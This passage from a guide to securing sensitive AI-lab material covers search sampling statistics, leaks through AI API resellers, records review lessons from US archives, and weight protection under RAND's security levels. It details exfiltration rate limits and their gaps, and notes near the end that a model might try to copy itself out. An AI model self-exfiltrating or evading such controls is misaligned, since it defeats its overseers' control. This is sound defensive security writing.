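This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.1%, or roughly 3 ÷ 3,000. The laboratory can therefore take 0.1% as a 95% upper bound on *p*, which corresponds to about 976 missed files among the 975,600 unflagged documents. If the sample contains one sensitive document, the upper bound rises to about 0.158%, or about 1,540 missed files.

These bounds can be turned into a minimum for recall, assuming reviewers have confirmed all 4,500 sensitive documents that the search flagged:

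| Sensitive documents in the sample | Most that the search plausibly missed | Lowest plausible recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 976 | 82% |
| 1 | 1,540 | 75% |
| 2 | 2,050 | 69% |

With 500 missed files among the 975,600, the sample would contain none about 21% of the time, one about 33% of the time, and two or more the rest of the time. The search has 90% recall, but a sample of this size cannot prove it. To show that the search had missed no more than 100 files, the laboratory would have to read about 29,300 unflagged documents and find nothing. That would take longer than reading everything the search flagged.

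#### How a low miss rate can hide poor recall

Suppose a much worse search flags only 500 of the 5,000 sensitive documents, along with the same 19,900 harmless ones. Of the 979,600 documents left unflagged, 4,500 are sensitive, or about 0.46%. The laboratory could truthfully report that more than 99.5% of the unflagged documents are harmless, even though the search missed 90% of the sensitive ones.

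Only 0.5% of the documents in the whole collection are sensitive, so a search that flagged nothing would have a miss rate of just 0.5%. When sensitive files are rare, the miss rate is low no matter how bad the search is. A better way to judge a search is to compare the estimated number of missed files with the number found.

#### Getting an honest sample

The sample must come from all the unflagged documents. Some of the files that fell just short of the cut-off are worth reading too, because reviewers will find more sensitive files per hour among them. But reading these reveals little about sensitive files that the software ranked near the bottom, perhaps because it had not been given any similar examples.

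The most experienced reviewer available should read the sample, because a sensitive file they fail to recognise counts as harmless. In the opioid study, the contract lawyers rejected 34% of the documents the expert accepted. If the reviewer overlooked sensitive files at that rate, finding none in the sample would be consistent with about 1,480 missed files instead of 976.

When the sample does contain a sensitive file, reviewers should work out why the search missed it and look for others like it. If they then change the search, they need a fresh sample to test the new version. The old sample would make the new search look better than it is, because they adjusted the search to catch the files in that sample.

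### The search tool is itself an exposure

A tool that searches the whole collection needs permission to read all of it, so its account may have wider access than any employee's. To search quickly, the tool builds an index that puts text from many restricted folders in one place. The list of flagged files is even more useful to an intruder. In the invented example, someone who stole the list could ignore 97.6% of the collection and read the language model's notes to learn what was dangerous about each remaining file.

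The laboratory should run the search on machines with no internet connection, using an account that can only read files and that expires when the work ends. It should tightly restrict access to the index and results from the start, and each reviewer should see only their own batch. When the review is over, the laboratory should delete the index and any logs of the model's input, but keep the record of decisions. A simple classifier also needs protection, because the words it has learned to look for may include secret project names.

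#### What US agencies may put into an AI system

In Notice 2026-01, the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO, 2026) prohibits federal agency staff from entering classified information or controlled unclassified information (CUI) into an AI system that is "Internet-enabled". The ban also covers systems connected to infrastructure outside the agency's control, or to environments that do not meet the standards for the information.

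The notice, dated 30 March, has a large effect on searches for unmarked material, though it does not mention them. The CUI rules also cover unmarked files, so an agency cannot know which files the ban applies to until it has reviewed them. The safe course is to keep the whole collection off any system where CUI is forbidden.

The notice also uses the terms "open" and "closed" AI systems, which can mislead. A closed system's behaviour changes only if its developers or administrators change it. This description does not depend on who can see the data, so a closed system on a vendor's server could still fall under the ban. Another type takes in outside information but does not pass on what users type. ISOO says this type protects data better, but if the system reads the live web, it would seem to be "Internet-enabled" and therefore banned. The notice advises agencies to involve their information,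 security, CUI and classification officials when deciding which systems to allow.

Private laboratories need not follow the notice for their own research, but HD Moore's experiment with secrets planted in requests to AI services suggests that they have good reason to apply a similar rule.

#### What happened to two million planted secrets

The experiment ran from July to November 2026. The secrets included keys to accounts on AWS, Amazon's cloud service. Moore also sent identical requests for the same model through different resellers to see whether a leak depended on the reseller.

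*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports breaches at three providers, as well as stolen prompts and privacy settings that did not work. Intruders used the stolen AWS keys to make tens of thousands of requests. According to UA.News, they looked for stored files and passwords, tried to switch on AI models, and created new user accounts so that they could return. Some of the stolen prompts came from requests that the provider had rejected before they reached a model, so Moore thinks the intruders were copying data where it entered the provider's systems.

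Some prompts leaked without any break-in. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords* reports that several resellers could read and keep customers' prompts using standard logging features. One planted link eventually appeared in a company's internal chat in China. Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* describes another case, in which someone in China opened a link 24 days after Moore sent it, and several other devices opened it later.

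Moore, quoted by Cybernews, said the privacy settings failed because "a privacy flag only binds the first hop". A customer's agreement with one company may do little to control the next company that handles the request.

Someone using a stolen key to create accounts is hard to explain innocently, but an opened link is weaker evidence because automatic software sometimes follows links it finds in text. The method also misses anyone who reads a prompt and leaves the bait alone, so the true number of leaks could be higher. Dragos sells security products and so has a commercial interest in the subject, but the industry took the findings seriously. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many AI hosts, removed three providers and stopped listing 125 connections as storing no data until they pass a check, according to Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers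 Catch Months of Prompt Theft*. Neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has named the three providers.

Sending a document search along such a route would be unusually risky. An employee might paste one file into an AI service, but the search would send the whole collection, with instructions explaining what makes a file valuable. Filters that remove passwords and keys would not help much, since a transcript of a successful attack doesn't resemble either.

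Moore recommends running models on the organisation's own hardware where possible, and otherwise dealing directly with a major provider. In the test by Larooij and Graus, the local model's best recall was 80% and the commercial model's was 81%, so keeping the documents in-house meant missing only slightly more sentences. The choice is even easier for an AI developer, which can run one of its own models on an isolated machine.

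If an organisation does use an outside service, it can first repeat Moore's test on a small scale. Before sending any real documents, it can submit a few hundred harmless files, each containing a unique link and a fake key, through the route it plans to use. Any use of a key should end the trial. Because one of Moore's links went unused for 24 days, a week without activity is not enough to show that the route is safe.

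## Reviewing records and correcting mistakes

A search produces a list of flagged files, many of them harmless, and someone has to read each one and decide what to do with it. Reviewers will wrongly clear some sensitive files and wrongly restrict some harmless ones. The second mistake is harder to notice, because a leaked file may cause visible trouble, while a harmless file can stay restricted for years without anyone questioning it. Some of the most detailed evidence on these mistakes comes from the US National Archives, where auditors re-read a sample of the records that agencies had restricted.

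### Reading one record

The reviewer should know the subject well enough to tell a working attack from a description of one, but should not be the file's author. If the file contains another team's work, that team should have a say. In its 2006 *Audit of the Withdrawal of Records from Public Access*, the Information Security Oversight Office found that agencies were more likely to restrict a record wrongly when the supposed secret belonged to a different agency.

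A reviewer also needs to know which project the file came from, who has already had access to it, and whether the same content is public. In 2006 Pentagon reviewers blacked out charts of missile numbers in an old history of missile defence, although the defence secretary had published the same charts in 1971. Burr (2006) concludes in *How Many and Where Were the Nukes?* that the reviewers did not know where the charts came from.

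The review can end in five ways.

| Outcome | When to choose it | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Leave open | The file adds nothing to what is public, or could do only minor harm | Label it "assessed, no restriction" |
| Restrict | The sensitive content runs through the whole file | Name the people or team who keep access |
| Split | The rest of the file still makes sense without the sensitive part | Check that the open part does not give away what is missing |
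| Delete | Nobody needs the file and no law or contract requires it | Remove every copy, including backups |
| Refer to counsel | A law, contract or lawsuit may apply | Keep the file closed and unaltered until counsel answers |

Splitting a file takes longer than restricting all of it, but it can keep a lot of harmless material accessible. The Department of Energy's *Twenty-Fifth Report on Inadvertent Releases of Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data* (2007) describes a batch of US archive files in which reviewers found 515 documents containing nuclear weapons information. Only 1,193 of the 9,191 pages held any of it, but the public lost access to all 515 documents.

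The reviewer should record the decision in words a stranger could follow. For example, an entry might read: "Highly restricted. Pages 3 to 5 contain a tested script that breaks into unpatched mail servers, and one person could use it. Guide version 4. Review when the fix is released, or on 1 March at the latest." Abbreviations are risky. In one collection that ISOO examined, a handwritten "D" sometimes meant "deny" and sometimes "declassified", and "R" could mean "release" or "refer", which meant do not release.

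When the expiry date on a "restricted" file passes, the file can open to all staff unless its owner renews the restriction and gives a new reason. A "highly restricted" file should stay closed until someone has reviewed it, but the overdue review should appear on a list that managers see.

### When to delete and when the law forbids it

When a file is dangerous and has no further use, deleting it is better than protecting it, because a deleted file can't be stolen and doesn't need guarding. For example, if a finished training run left 40 intermediate checkpoints and the team needs only the last one, keeping the other 39 gives a thief more to steal. Spare copies of attack transcripts are also good candidates for deletion.

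Deleting anything that supports a safety claim is a poor choice, because an outsider may later ask to check it. Deletion is also a mistake soon after a break-in, when investigators need the logs. A second person from outside the team should approve each deletion, so that a team can't destroy a test result just because it is embarrassing.

An organisation may be legally required to keep records it would rather delete. In the United States, the duty to preserve evidence generally begins when an organisation can reasonably foresee a lawsuit, which may be well before one is filed. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime. Contracts can also set retention periods, and federal agencies may not discard official records without authority, however dangerous the contents. Counsel should therefore check the list of records before any bulk deletion.

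If a duty to preserve applies, the organisation can move a sealed, encrypted copy to offline storage and give access only to counsel and one custodian. Counsel should decide whether the organisation can delete the duplicates, because where a copy was kept and when it was made may be evidence.

### Marking a collection, and marking on reuse

Reading every transcript in a large folder can take days, so a reviewer can instead label the whole folder, which takes a few minutes and also covers files that staff add later. This works best when the files are similar, such as transcripts from a single biology test. The reviewer reads a random sample, chooses the label that the most sensitive files need, and displays it where every user will see it. The folder's access settings should match the label.

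The main drawback is that harmless files get the same treatment. In 2006 the Energy Department found nine pages of nuclear information on microfilm at the National Archives. It withdrew seven reels to secure those pages, and the reels also held 2,100 harmless pages, according to *Department of Energy Finds 9 Needles in Declassified Haystack* by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. A file may also lose its label when someone copies it out of the folder.

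Marking on reuse means leaving old files unlabelled until somebody wants to use one in new work. If staff reuse 200 of 50,000 old files in a year, reviewers have to assess only those 200. The other 49,800 still need restricted access, because a thief can take them just as easily. The method also depends on a busy employee noticing that an old file is sensitive.

Review on demand can also slow people down. The National Archives was short of staff and left some boxes unprocessed until a researcher asked for them. ISOO observed that researchers pressed for time often gave up if they had to make a special request and wait several days. The rules for controlled unclassified information (CUI) allow versions of both methods for older government records. An AI laboratory can combine them by labelling the folder now and assessing individual files when someone needs to take them out.

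### Measuring whether reviewers agree

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between reviewers and corrects for matches due to chance, which are common when most files are harmless. It is 1 when the reviewers always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than expected by chance.

Suppose two reviewers separately label the same 1,000 files. Each marks 18% as sensitive, and they agree on 90%.

| | B: sensitive | B: harmless | Total |
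|---|---|---|---|
| A: sensitive | 130 | 50 | 180 |
| A: harmless | 50 | 770 | 820 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

If they had chosen at random at these rates, both would have marked a file sensitive 0.18 × 0.18 = 3.24% of the time and harmless 0.82 × 0.82 = 67.24% of the time. Their expected agreement is the sum, 70.48%. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most there could have been:

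κ = (0.90 − 0.7048) ÷ (1 − 0.7048) ≈ 0.66

That level of agreement may not be good enough here, though many researchers would call it substantial. The two reviewers disagreed about 100 of the 230 files that at least one of them marked sensitive. If either had worked alone, 50 files that the other wanted to protect would have stayed open.

Kappa depends heavily on what share of files the reviewers mark. If each had marked only 6% and they still agreed on 90%, kappa would have been about 0.11. The organisation should therefore not compare figures from very different test sets. Small tests are also unreliable. The margin of error around 0.66 is roughly 0.06 either way with 1,000 files, but about 0.2 with 100. A high kappa does not prove that the labels are right, because two reviewers can share a misunderstanding.

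Before reviewers discuss a file they labeled differently, each should write down which test in the sensitivity guide led to their label. If they disagree about a fact, such as whether a method has been published, one of them can look it up. If they read the guide differently, the guide's owner should decide which reading is right, add the file as a worked example, and have reviewers recheck earlier files that raised the same question.

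A disputed file keeps the stricter label until somebody settles the dispute, with a deadline of perhaps a week. Reviewers should not settle disputes by trading concessions, because that hides the flaw in the guide. Comparing how many files each reviewer marked also helps explain why they disagree. In the example, each marked 180, so neither is stricter overall and the guide is probably unclear. If one had marked 260 and the other 100, the organisation should first look at how it trained them.

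### Open records withdrawn from the National Archives

Between 1999 and 2006, several US agencies withdrew records that were already open to the public at the National Archives and presidential libraries, mostly because they believed earlier reviewers had released secrets by mistake. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) began an audit after a researcher, Matthew Aid, complained that historical records had disappeared. ISOO found ten separate withdrawal efforts, which had removed at least 25,315 records.

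The auditors sampled 1,353 records from five of these efforts. They judged 64% of the withdrawals justified, 24% unjustified and 12% questionable.

| Review | Records withdrawn | Sampled | Justified | Questionable | Unjustified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 17,702 | 403 | 74% | 18% | 8% |
| CIA, State Department intelligence files | 3,147 | 427 | 50% | 18% | 32% |
| Kennedy Library | 816 | 251 | 98% | 2% | 0% |
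| CIA, files that a researcher had put online | 254 | 138 | 78% | 9% | 13% |
| Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) | 134 | 134 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The overall figures overstate how often reviewers misjudged a record's contents. The auditors counted all 134 FEMA records as unjustified because the rules at the time forbade the agency to reclassify them, even if they contained secrets. Without those records, the unjustified share falls to about 15%. The CIA's State Department files also made up almost a third of the sample but only a seventh of the withdrawals in the table. Weighting each effort by its size gives about 71% justified, 17% questionable and 12% unjustified. These estimates are rough because many boxes were unavailable and the auditors sometimes took the next one on the shelf instead.

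One cause of the errors was that reviewers checked whether the rules allowed them to restrict a record but seldom considered whether they should. Many of the withdrawals that the auditors accepted as justified met the rules only because a CIA official was listed as having received a copy. Some of the withdrawn information was already in published government histories. Withdrawing a public record can also do harm by drawing attention to it. The National Archives raised this concern, but some agencies disregarded it.

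The CIA's treatment of the State Department files was worse. It judged that 32% of the records it had picked out could be released in full, but then withheld all of them, along with a similar number of unclassified records, to disguise which ones contained secrets. If an AI laboratory labeled harmless transcripts as sensitive for the same reason, its staff could no longer trust its labels.

Whether a record is released can depend heavily on who makes the final decision. Staff at the Kennedy Library picked out 405 records that they thought the library might have lacked authority to release, and sent them to the agencies concerned. The agencies cleared 319 in full, released 62 with some parts removed and kept 18 closed, with six undecided. Yet auditors found almost every sampled withdrawal at the library justified, probably because they applied the guidance the staff had at the time, while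 the agencies could decide that an old secret no longer mattered. A cautious reviewer can therefore follow the guidance correctly and still restrict files that their owners would be willing to release.

Because records were poor, auditors often could not tell who had released a document or under what authority. The National Archives had also signed secret agreements with the CIA and the Air Force about the withdrawals. After the audit, the agencies agreed to announce how many records they withdrew, and ISOO's *FY 2006 Report of Withdrawals* began listing withdrawals by quarter and agency.

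### The search for nuclear weapons information

Congress ordered a separate search after agencies released old files containing nuclear weapons information. The Energy Department looked for "restricted data", the legal category that covers weapon design, and "formerly restricted data", which mainly concerns the military use of weapons, such as their numbers and locations. Despite its name, this second category is still secret.

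Richardson (2000), then energy secretary, sent Congress a plan that sorted whole series of files by how likely they were to contain nuclear information before anyone read them page by page. An agency could exempt a series from page-by-page review if it was "highly unlikely" to contain such information, but had to record why. Specially trained reviewers read every page of the series that were likely to contain it. Other agency staff read the uncertain series, and if they found any nuclear information, marked or unmarked, the whole series moved into the likely group.

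The specialists took a five-day course, with practical exercises and an exam, on recognising nuclear information in records that had no nuclear marking. They could set a record aside but could not declassify it.

Aftergood (2006) reports in *DOE Reports on Inadvertent Disclosures of Classified Info* that by August 2006 the department had surveyed about 204 million pages for nearly $22 million, or about 11 cents a page. It had found 2,766 documents, at a cost of almost $8,000 each.

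Results varied widely between batches. The microfilm search found nine pages in 2,591,400, or about one in 288,000, according to the Department of Energy. The next report listed 736 pages among some 465,000, or about one in 630. This difference is a strong argument for sorting collections before reading them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inadvertent Disclosures of DOE Classified Info Drop Sharply* (2006) suggested that the microfilm error rate was already about as low as a sensible policy could achieve. Catching mistakes before release also avoids having to withdraw documents. Early in the programme, the Department of Energy stopped about 2,250 wrongly declassified documents before they reached the public.

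Better marking would have prevented only some of the releases. Of the 515 mistakenly released documents in the 2007 report, 307 had faulty markings, which the department thought might have contributed to the mistake. The other 208 did not. All 36 documents in one group of State Department files had faulty markings, compared with 20 of 137 in one group from the Army.

The department defended the search by arguing that early bomb designs are simpler and so more useful to a country building its first weapon. But most of the withdrawn pages held formerly restricted data. Burr agrees that designs should be protected but argues that better guidelines would have kept reviewers from withholding pages with little or no sensitivity. He also found that reviewers had released a 1964 defence memo in 1999 and again in 2006, with very different passages blacked out each time.

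### The 2002 instruction on weapons of mass destruction

On 19 March 2002, six months after the September 11 attacks, the White House told every federal department to re-examine how it protected information that could help someone build or use weapons of mass destruction. *Action to Safeguard Information Regarding Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Card, 2002) gave them 90 days to report that they had finished or how far they had got.

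The attached guidance applied to unmarked records of any age. Officials were to classify a record if it could reasonably be expected to help with such weapons and the government had never properly released it. For other "sensitive but unclassified" information, they were to weigh the benefits of open scientific exchange against the need for protection, case by case.

That second category had no agreed definition. According to the Center for Effective Government's *Sensitive but Unclassified* (2002), White House budget officials were still preparing to define it in September, well after the 90-day deadline. The instruction also moved slowly through departments. The energy secretary passed it to his staff on 30 May, 18 days before the deadline (Abraham 2002).

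It is hard to tell what the reviews achieved. When the National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University, requested records of them, the FBI and several other agencies said they had none. The agencies may not have done the reviews, or may not have recorded them. An AI company that orders an urgent review after a scare could easily end up unable to tell what it achieved, so it should require each team to report how many files it read and what it decided.

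### What carries over to AI research

The sorting method would also work well in a laboratory, which can sample each project's folder, exempt those very unlikely to hold anything dangerous, and assign its best reviewers to the rest. The laboratory can also copy the practical training, with real transcripts and a final test. The most useful lesson from the audit is to have someone independent re-read a sample of the restricted files, since checking only the cleared files will never reveal files that were restricted unnecessarily.

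The error rates from the archive records do not apply to a laboratory reading its old files for the first time. Those records had already been through at least one release process, so few secrets remained in them, and the laboratory should expect to find more.

Sensitivity can also change faster in AI research than in the archive. Most of the archive records were over 25 years old, and a 1950s bomb design can still help a beginner. An attack transcript can become harmless or more dangerous much sooner, as users install fixes and models improve. A laboratory therefore needs expiry dates set months ahead.

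The archive withdrawals became known because an outside historian noticed that documents were missing. Nobody outside a private laboratory would notice a missing design note, and employees may never have known it existed, so the laboratory has to create its own way for people to object.

### An appeal process

An appeal system can fail if it decides cases too slowly, as happened in the US government. The Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP) hears appeals when agencies refuse to declassify information or take too long to answer. ISCAP (2019) reported that it had received 60 appeals that year and decided 24, with 1,286 waiting. At that pace, clearing the queue would have taken more than 50 years, even with no new appeals.

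The queue still held over 1,200 appeals in August 2026, more than half of them because an agency had missed a deadline, according to ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026). The panel can now send such a case back for an expedited decision, under procedures ISOO (2026) issued that month. An agency that ignored a request for a year then gets another year, so the change may reduce the panel's workload more than the requester's wait.

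The new procedures also require agencies to revise their classification guides to reflect the panel's rulings and to point out other pending cases that a ruling might affect. Both requirements are worth copying. LLRX's *Unlocking History* (2024) had argued that treating rulings as precedents would reduce the number of appeals.

A laboratory's process can be much shorter. The deadlines below are suggestions.

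1. Anyone refused a file, including an outside evaluator, can appeal by saying what they need it for.
2. The file's owner has five working days to grant access, offer a redacted copy or give a written reason for refusing.
3. If the owner refuses or does not reply, the appeal goes automatically to someone outside the owner's team, who has ten working days to decide.
4. The decision goes into the sensitivity guide, and reviewers apply it to similar files.

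If the person deciding the appeal misses the deadline, it goes to a senior manager.

People can appeal a restriction only if they know the file exists. The notices that replaced withdrawn records at the National Archives contained so little information that researchers could hardly tell whether a record was worth requesting. When a laboratory restricts a file, it should leave in its place at least a neutral title, a date, the general reason for the restriction and the name of someone to ask, unless those details would reveal the secret.

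### Signs of over-restriction

The share of appeals that succeed is the easiest sign to measure. In the 2018 financial year, the US panel fully declassified 55 of the 145 documents it decided, or 38%. This suggests that reviewers are too strict with contested files, but it does not mean that 38% of all secrets are unnecessary, because people choose which refusals to fight. A low number of appeals is not reassuring. According to LLRX's account of the US system, a small group of researchers files much of the caseload, and most people who are refused probably give up.

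To see whether anyone is reviewing old decisions, the laboratory should count how many restrictions have passed their expiry date without a review, and how many owners renewed. If nearly every owner renews with the same sentence as last time, the expiry dates are no longer making owners reconsider the restrictions.

Delays are harder to see because they affect other teams' schedules. The laboratory can log the days between each request and its answer, count the requests that people abandon, and ask project leads what they postponed or did without. A two-week wait may be acceptable for a checkpoint but unreasonable for a note someone needs in order to fix a bug.

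All three measures miss restrictions that nobody has challenged, so the laboratory should also have someone re-read a random sample of restricted files each year. If 20 out of 100 no longer need protection, the true share is probably between 13% and 29%, or roughly 260 to 580 files in a laboratory with 2,000 restricted files. The reviewer can lift the restrictions on those 20 straight away and then search for other files restricted for the same reasons.

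## Protecting model weights

The weights of an unreleased leading model clearly need protection, because a thief could use them almost at once. RAND (2024) explains in *Securing AI Model Weights* that the thief would need only computing power and the model's architecture. The computing power would cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (the words and parts of words that a model processes), and the thief might be able to work out the architecture from the weights. The thief would avoid the cost of training, estimated at $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

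Weights are also the easiest asset to isolate. Most people who use a model only send it text and read its answers, so a developer can keep the weights behind a service that returns only the answers. The weights of the largest models take up terabytes, so a copy is slow to transfer and fairly easy to notice. Architectures and training data are harder to isolate because an engineer can remember an architecture, and much training data comes from public sources that the developer doesn't control.

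### Ranking the copies

Besides the current model, an inventory may turn up several other kinds of copy:

- Old checkpoints, including ones from projects that the developer abandoned.
- Variants trained without refusals, which testers use to see what a model can do when it doesn't decline requests. A thief who took one would not have to remove any safeguards.
- Specialised fine-tunes. A model with extra training in hacking may beat a larger general model at that one task.
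- Compressed copies. RAND advises developers to assume that a version with only four bits per weight still works well.

The developer should protect the most capable copies first, and age is a poor guide to which those are. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, writes that once a developer has demonstrated a capability, the cost of reproducing it tends to fall as hardware improves and knowledge spreads. An old checkpoint therefore usually gives a thief less of an advantage each year. Puri (2026) collected test scores for over 5,000 language models and found that abilities once limited to leading systems had spread to models that run on consumer devices.

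But an old checkpoint can also become more capable than it was when first tested. Puri attributes part of the trend to agentic workflows, and a thief could build the same workflows around a stolen checkpoint. The developer should therefore retest old models with current tools and compare the results with those of the best model anyone can download.

Suppose an inventory lists a two-year-old general checkpoint, a year-old model fine-tuned for hacking and a four-bit copy of the current model. The four-bit copy is the first priority for protection because it is nearly as good as the original. The hacking model comes second if it still beats public models at hacking. The general checkpoint comes last unless its weights reveal an unpublished technique. With hundreds of checkpoints, the developer can test the strongest from each project and give that project's other checkpoints the same rank until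 someone tests them.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories that range from running unauthorised code to bribing staff. Attackers have already used the vast majority of them. One method is to take a less secure copy, so a single forgotten checkpoint can expose the weights even if every other copy is well guarded.

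The experts rated how feasible each attack was for five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. RAND then defined five security levels, one for each class. It generally placed a defence at the lowest level where attackers could plausibly carry out the attack it stops. RAND has since named these the weight security levels, WSL1 to WSL5. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

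| Level | Attacker | Resources for one operation | Main measures added |
|---|---|---|---|
| WSL1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Encryption, restricted access, access logs, a yearly internal review |
| WSL2 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, hardware security keys, searches for stray copies, an outside security test |
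| WSL3 | Criminal group or insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million. An insider has less money but more access | A few central stores, software that prevents copying, approval by several people, staff screening |
| WSL4 | Leading state hacking group | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, plus help from the state | Physically separate storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, protection while the model runs |
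| WSL5 | Top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, plus decades of preparation | A completely isolated network or tamperproof devices, armed guards, nobody alone with the system |

The budgets understate what states can do, because a state that has already built a hacking tool can reuse it at little extra cost. Eight of the 38 attacks are probably infeasible for the first three classes but feasible for states. A company that plans only for criminals may never have considered these eight attacks.

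The experts largely agreed about WSL1 and WSL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought WSL3 would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. A company can treat the first two levels as a checklist, but above that it needs to decide which attackers it expects.

In later RAND work, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept this framework's attacker classes and weight measures and added separate levels for algorithmic insights. A company can choose different levels for weights and insights, such as WSL4 for its weights and the second insight level for its research.

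The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI developers, data centre operators and government specialists, produced the main extension of the top level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), first published in draft in March 2026, concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. Under the draft, developers would keep their most capable models in "weight enclaves", isolated areas within a network that has no outside connections. Each enclave would occupy a single site and run only code that the developer had tested and signed.

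### Fewer copies, fewer people and two-person approval

The developer should first delete every copy of the weights it can, because each remaining copy needs all the other controls. It should then make new copies hard to create. At WSL3, several people must approve each new full copy, and one of them must be a senior executive such as the head of information security.

The developer moves the remaining copies into a central store. WSL2 allows weights only on servers, so a researcher can't keep them on a laptop. WSL3 limits them to a few locations managed by a central team, on machines that aren't used for less secure work. The developer may still need separate copies for training, research and customers.

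Fewer people should then have access. At WSL3, even authorised staff can't read the weights directly, because anyone who can read a file can copy it. RAND suggests three ways for them to work instead:

- They can use functions that the security team has checked, such as one that accepts text and returns an answer. The check has to be thorough. A function that returns one weight at a time looks harmless, but someone could call it repeatedly until they had the whole model.
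- Up to 100 people can run their own code on the weights if a strict limit applies to how much data comes out.
- Up to 50 people can work freely in an isolated room with no network connection, as long as no electronic devices enter or leave.

Only 20 people should be able to make full copies of the weights. This limit would disrupt research, since many popular tools for debugging models or studying how they work need full access to the weights. Some of the experts said weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Checked functions ease the conflict between security and research, because a researcher who can get results through them doesn't need access to the weights themselves.

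At WSL3, at least two people must approve any change to sensitive code, including the code that enforces these protections. The rule is useless if an engineer can force a change through or edit the files directly. WSL4 adds a delay of at least 24 hours, so that an attacker who has taken over two employees' computers can't propose a change from one and approve it from the other overnight.

### Encryption and the gap while a model runs

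Encryption protects weights on a disk or in transit if the keys are stored elsewhere. It protects them much less while the model runs, because the chip has to decrypt the weights to calculate with them. An intruder who controls the machine then may be able to read the decrypted weights from memory.

Confidential computing is meant to close this gap by having the hardware set aside a protected area that the rest of the machine can't read. RAND recommends creating the decryption key inside that area and keeping it there, running only approved code there, and releasing only the model's answers. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was important, but in 2024 the technology was not ready for routine use on AI chips.

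Hardware protection for model weights still had gaps in March 2026. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a protected area in the machine's main processor to isolate their memory, so the AI chip can't isolate it alone. Commercial designs also aren't intended to resist physical attacks. Current designs don't stop an attacker from combining permitted operations to extract data that no single operation would release.

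A 2024 research design called Ascend-CC lets the AI chip control its own memory, but new security features take years to reach products. Developers therefore have to ask chip makers for these features long before they need them. In the meantime, guards and locked rooms have to provide some of the protection the chips lack.

### How long a theft would take

If an intruder gets past the other controls, a limit on outgoing data can still slow the theft. At WSL4 the limit must be in the hardware, for example in a cable that can't carry data any faster, so that an intruder can't remove it by changing a setting. The time a theft takes is:

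time = size in bits ÷ bits per second

A hypothetical model with one trillion parameters at two bytes each has 2 terabytes of weights. For WSL4, RAND suggests limiting total output in a year to about 5% of the size of the weights. For this model, the limit would be about 100 gigabytes a year, or 25 kilobits a second.

| What the thief takes | Size | At 1 gigabit a second | At 1 megabit a second | At 5% a year |
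|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights | 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 185 days | 20 years |
| Four-bit copy | 500 gigabytes | 67 minutes | 46 days | 5 years |
| A quarter of the four-bit copy | 125 gigabytes | 17 minutes | 12 days | 15 months |
| Adapter | 100 megabytes | Under 1 second | 13 minutes | 9 hours |

Even a limit of 1 megabit a second would let almost two full copies out in a year. A delay of 46 days is also too short if nobody notices the intruder, and RAND says most intrusions by capable, persistent groups go undiscovered for years. At 5% a year, the four-bit copy would take so long that public models would overtake it well before the theft was complete, based on Epoch AI's estimate of how far they lag behind.

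The table includes a quarter of the model because many large models consist of partly separate "experts", and some of these might be dangerous without the rest. RAND advises developers to assume that the useful size of the weights is at most a tenth of their actual size, to allow for this and for better compression. That would reduce the limit for the invented model to 10 gigabytes a year, and the four-bit copy would take 50 years.

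The limit on how much data can be taken out has to apply to all accounts combined. In one of RAND's examples, each approved researcher may take out 1 gigabyte a month, and at most 50 accounts have this allowance. One researcher would need about 42 years to take out the four-bit copy of the hypothetical model, but someone who controlled all 50 accounts would need ten months.

The experts disagreed sharply about whether such limits are practical. If a token is about four bytes, 25 kilobits a second allows roughly 800 tokens a second, shared among all users. That is probably enough for a research team, but too little for a popular public service. Thiergart and colleagues suggest reducing output by removing a model's written reasoning before its answers leave the enclave, or by summarising results inside. Systems that need a lot of data can move into the enclave, where the limit doesn't apply.

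Training across several sites would be much harder to keep within the limit. Under the draft standard, developers would have to use encrypted drives to move any larger amount of data between enclaves. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this might make such training infeasible, and they want advice on whether long-distance network links could ever be secure enough to replace the drives.

### What a limit on outgoing data does not stop

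Even under a strict limit of 5% a year, a thief could copy out the 100-megabyte adapter in the example in nine hours. If the adapter modifies a model that anyone can download, the thief then has a complete working model. The developer should store valuable adapters as carefully as full weights and require someone to approve each file before it leaves.

Encryption keys are even smaller, at 32 bytes for a 256-bit key. An attacker who has already stolen an encrypted backup needs only the key to read it, and no practical limit on outbound data would stop the key from getting out. The same risk arises if a developer moves weights on encrypted drives and loses one. Developers should therefore keep the keys in a separate system from the encrypted data, under the control of different people.

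Thieves can also copy a model's abilities without taking its weights, by training another model on its answers. This is called distillation. The answers are ordinary output, so the developer has to look for suspicious patterns of use across many accounts. An intruder may not need a copy if they can run the model where it is and use its answers to plan an attack.

A small model's weights could be copied out quickly even under an output limit that protects a large model. The draft standard assumes that the weights are much larger than the output that users need, and calls for other controls where they are not. RAND likewise warns that output limits may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous. Puri's findings suggest that developers should plan for this, for example by keeping a small but dangerous model in an isolated room.

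The limit applies no matter who is sending the data, so it would also slow a model that tried to copy itself out. Thiergart and colleagues consider such an attempt a type of insider threat, but their first draft contains no measures specifically for it.

### Logging and outside tests

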